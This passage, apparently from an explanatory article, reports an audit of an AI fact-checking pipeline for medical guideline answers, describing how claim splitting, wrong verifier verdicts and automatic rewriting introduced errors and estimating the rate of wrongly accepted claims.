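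The genuine errors found in the audit were small. Many refutations concerned the same statement, so the 284 correct ones covered 59 distinct false claims. Of these, 25 had a wrong number, and six applied a rule to too many or too few patients. Another 14 got the strength or logic of a recommendation wrong, for example by changing "should be considered" to "is recommended". Only six cited a guideline for something it doesn't contain.

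With differences this small, the splitter has little room for error. If a guideline recommends a drug for patients over 75 with high blood pressure, a splitter that drops "over 75" changes the recommendation, even though the resulting claim has no unresolved pronouns and can be understood on its own.

A wrong verdict can add new errors when a program uses it to rewrite an answer. The final answers contained 49 genuine errors among the claims that the verifier had refuted, and the rewriting had introduced 17 of them. In 15 of the 75 distinct cases where the verifier had wrongly rejected a claim, GPT-5.4 turned a correct statement into a false one. An unresolved reference could cause the same kind of error, since the program would "correct" a statement that looked wrong only because the splitter had removed a name.

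Masimov and colleagues report that 1.7% of final answers contained a genuine error. That figure counts errors in claims the verifier still refuted but excludes errors in claims it accepted. A doctor who reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts found five that were wrong. The researchers had deliberately included all 11 claims that a second model disputed in a larger sample. After adjusting for this, they estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims are wrong, with a plausible range of 0.7% to 6.7%.

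An answer contained about seven accepted claims, so if the errors were spread at random, roughly one answer in five would include at least one wrongly accepted claim. For example, two answers put the threshold for a fast heart rhythm in the upper chambers at 175 beats per minute, while the guideline puts it at 170. The two thresholds give the same result for most patients, but a heart rate of 172 would be above the guideline's threshold and below the one in the answers.
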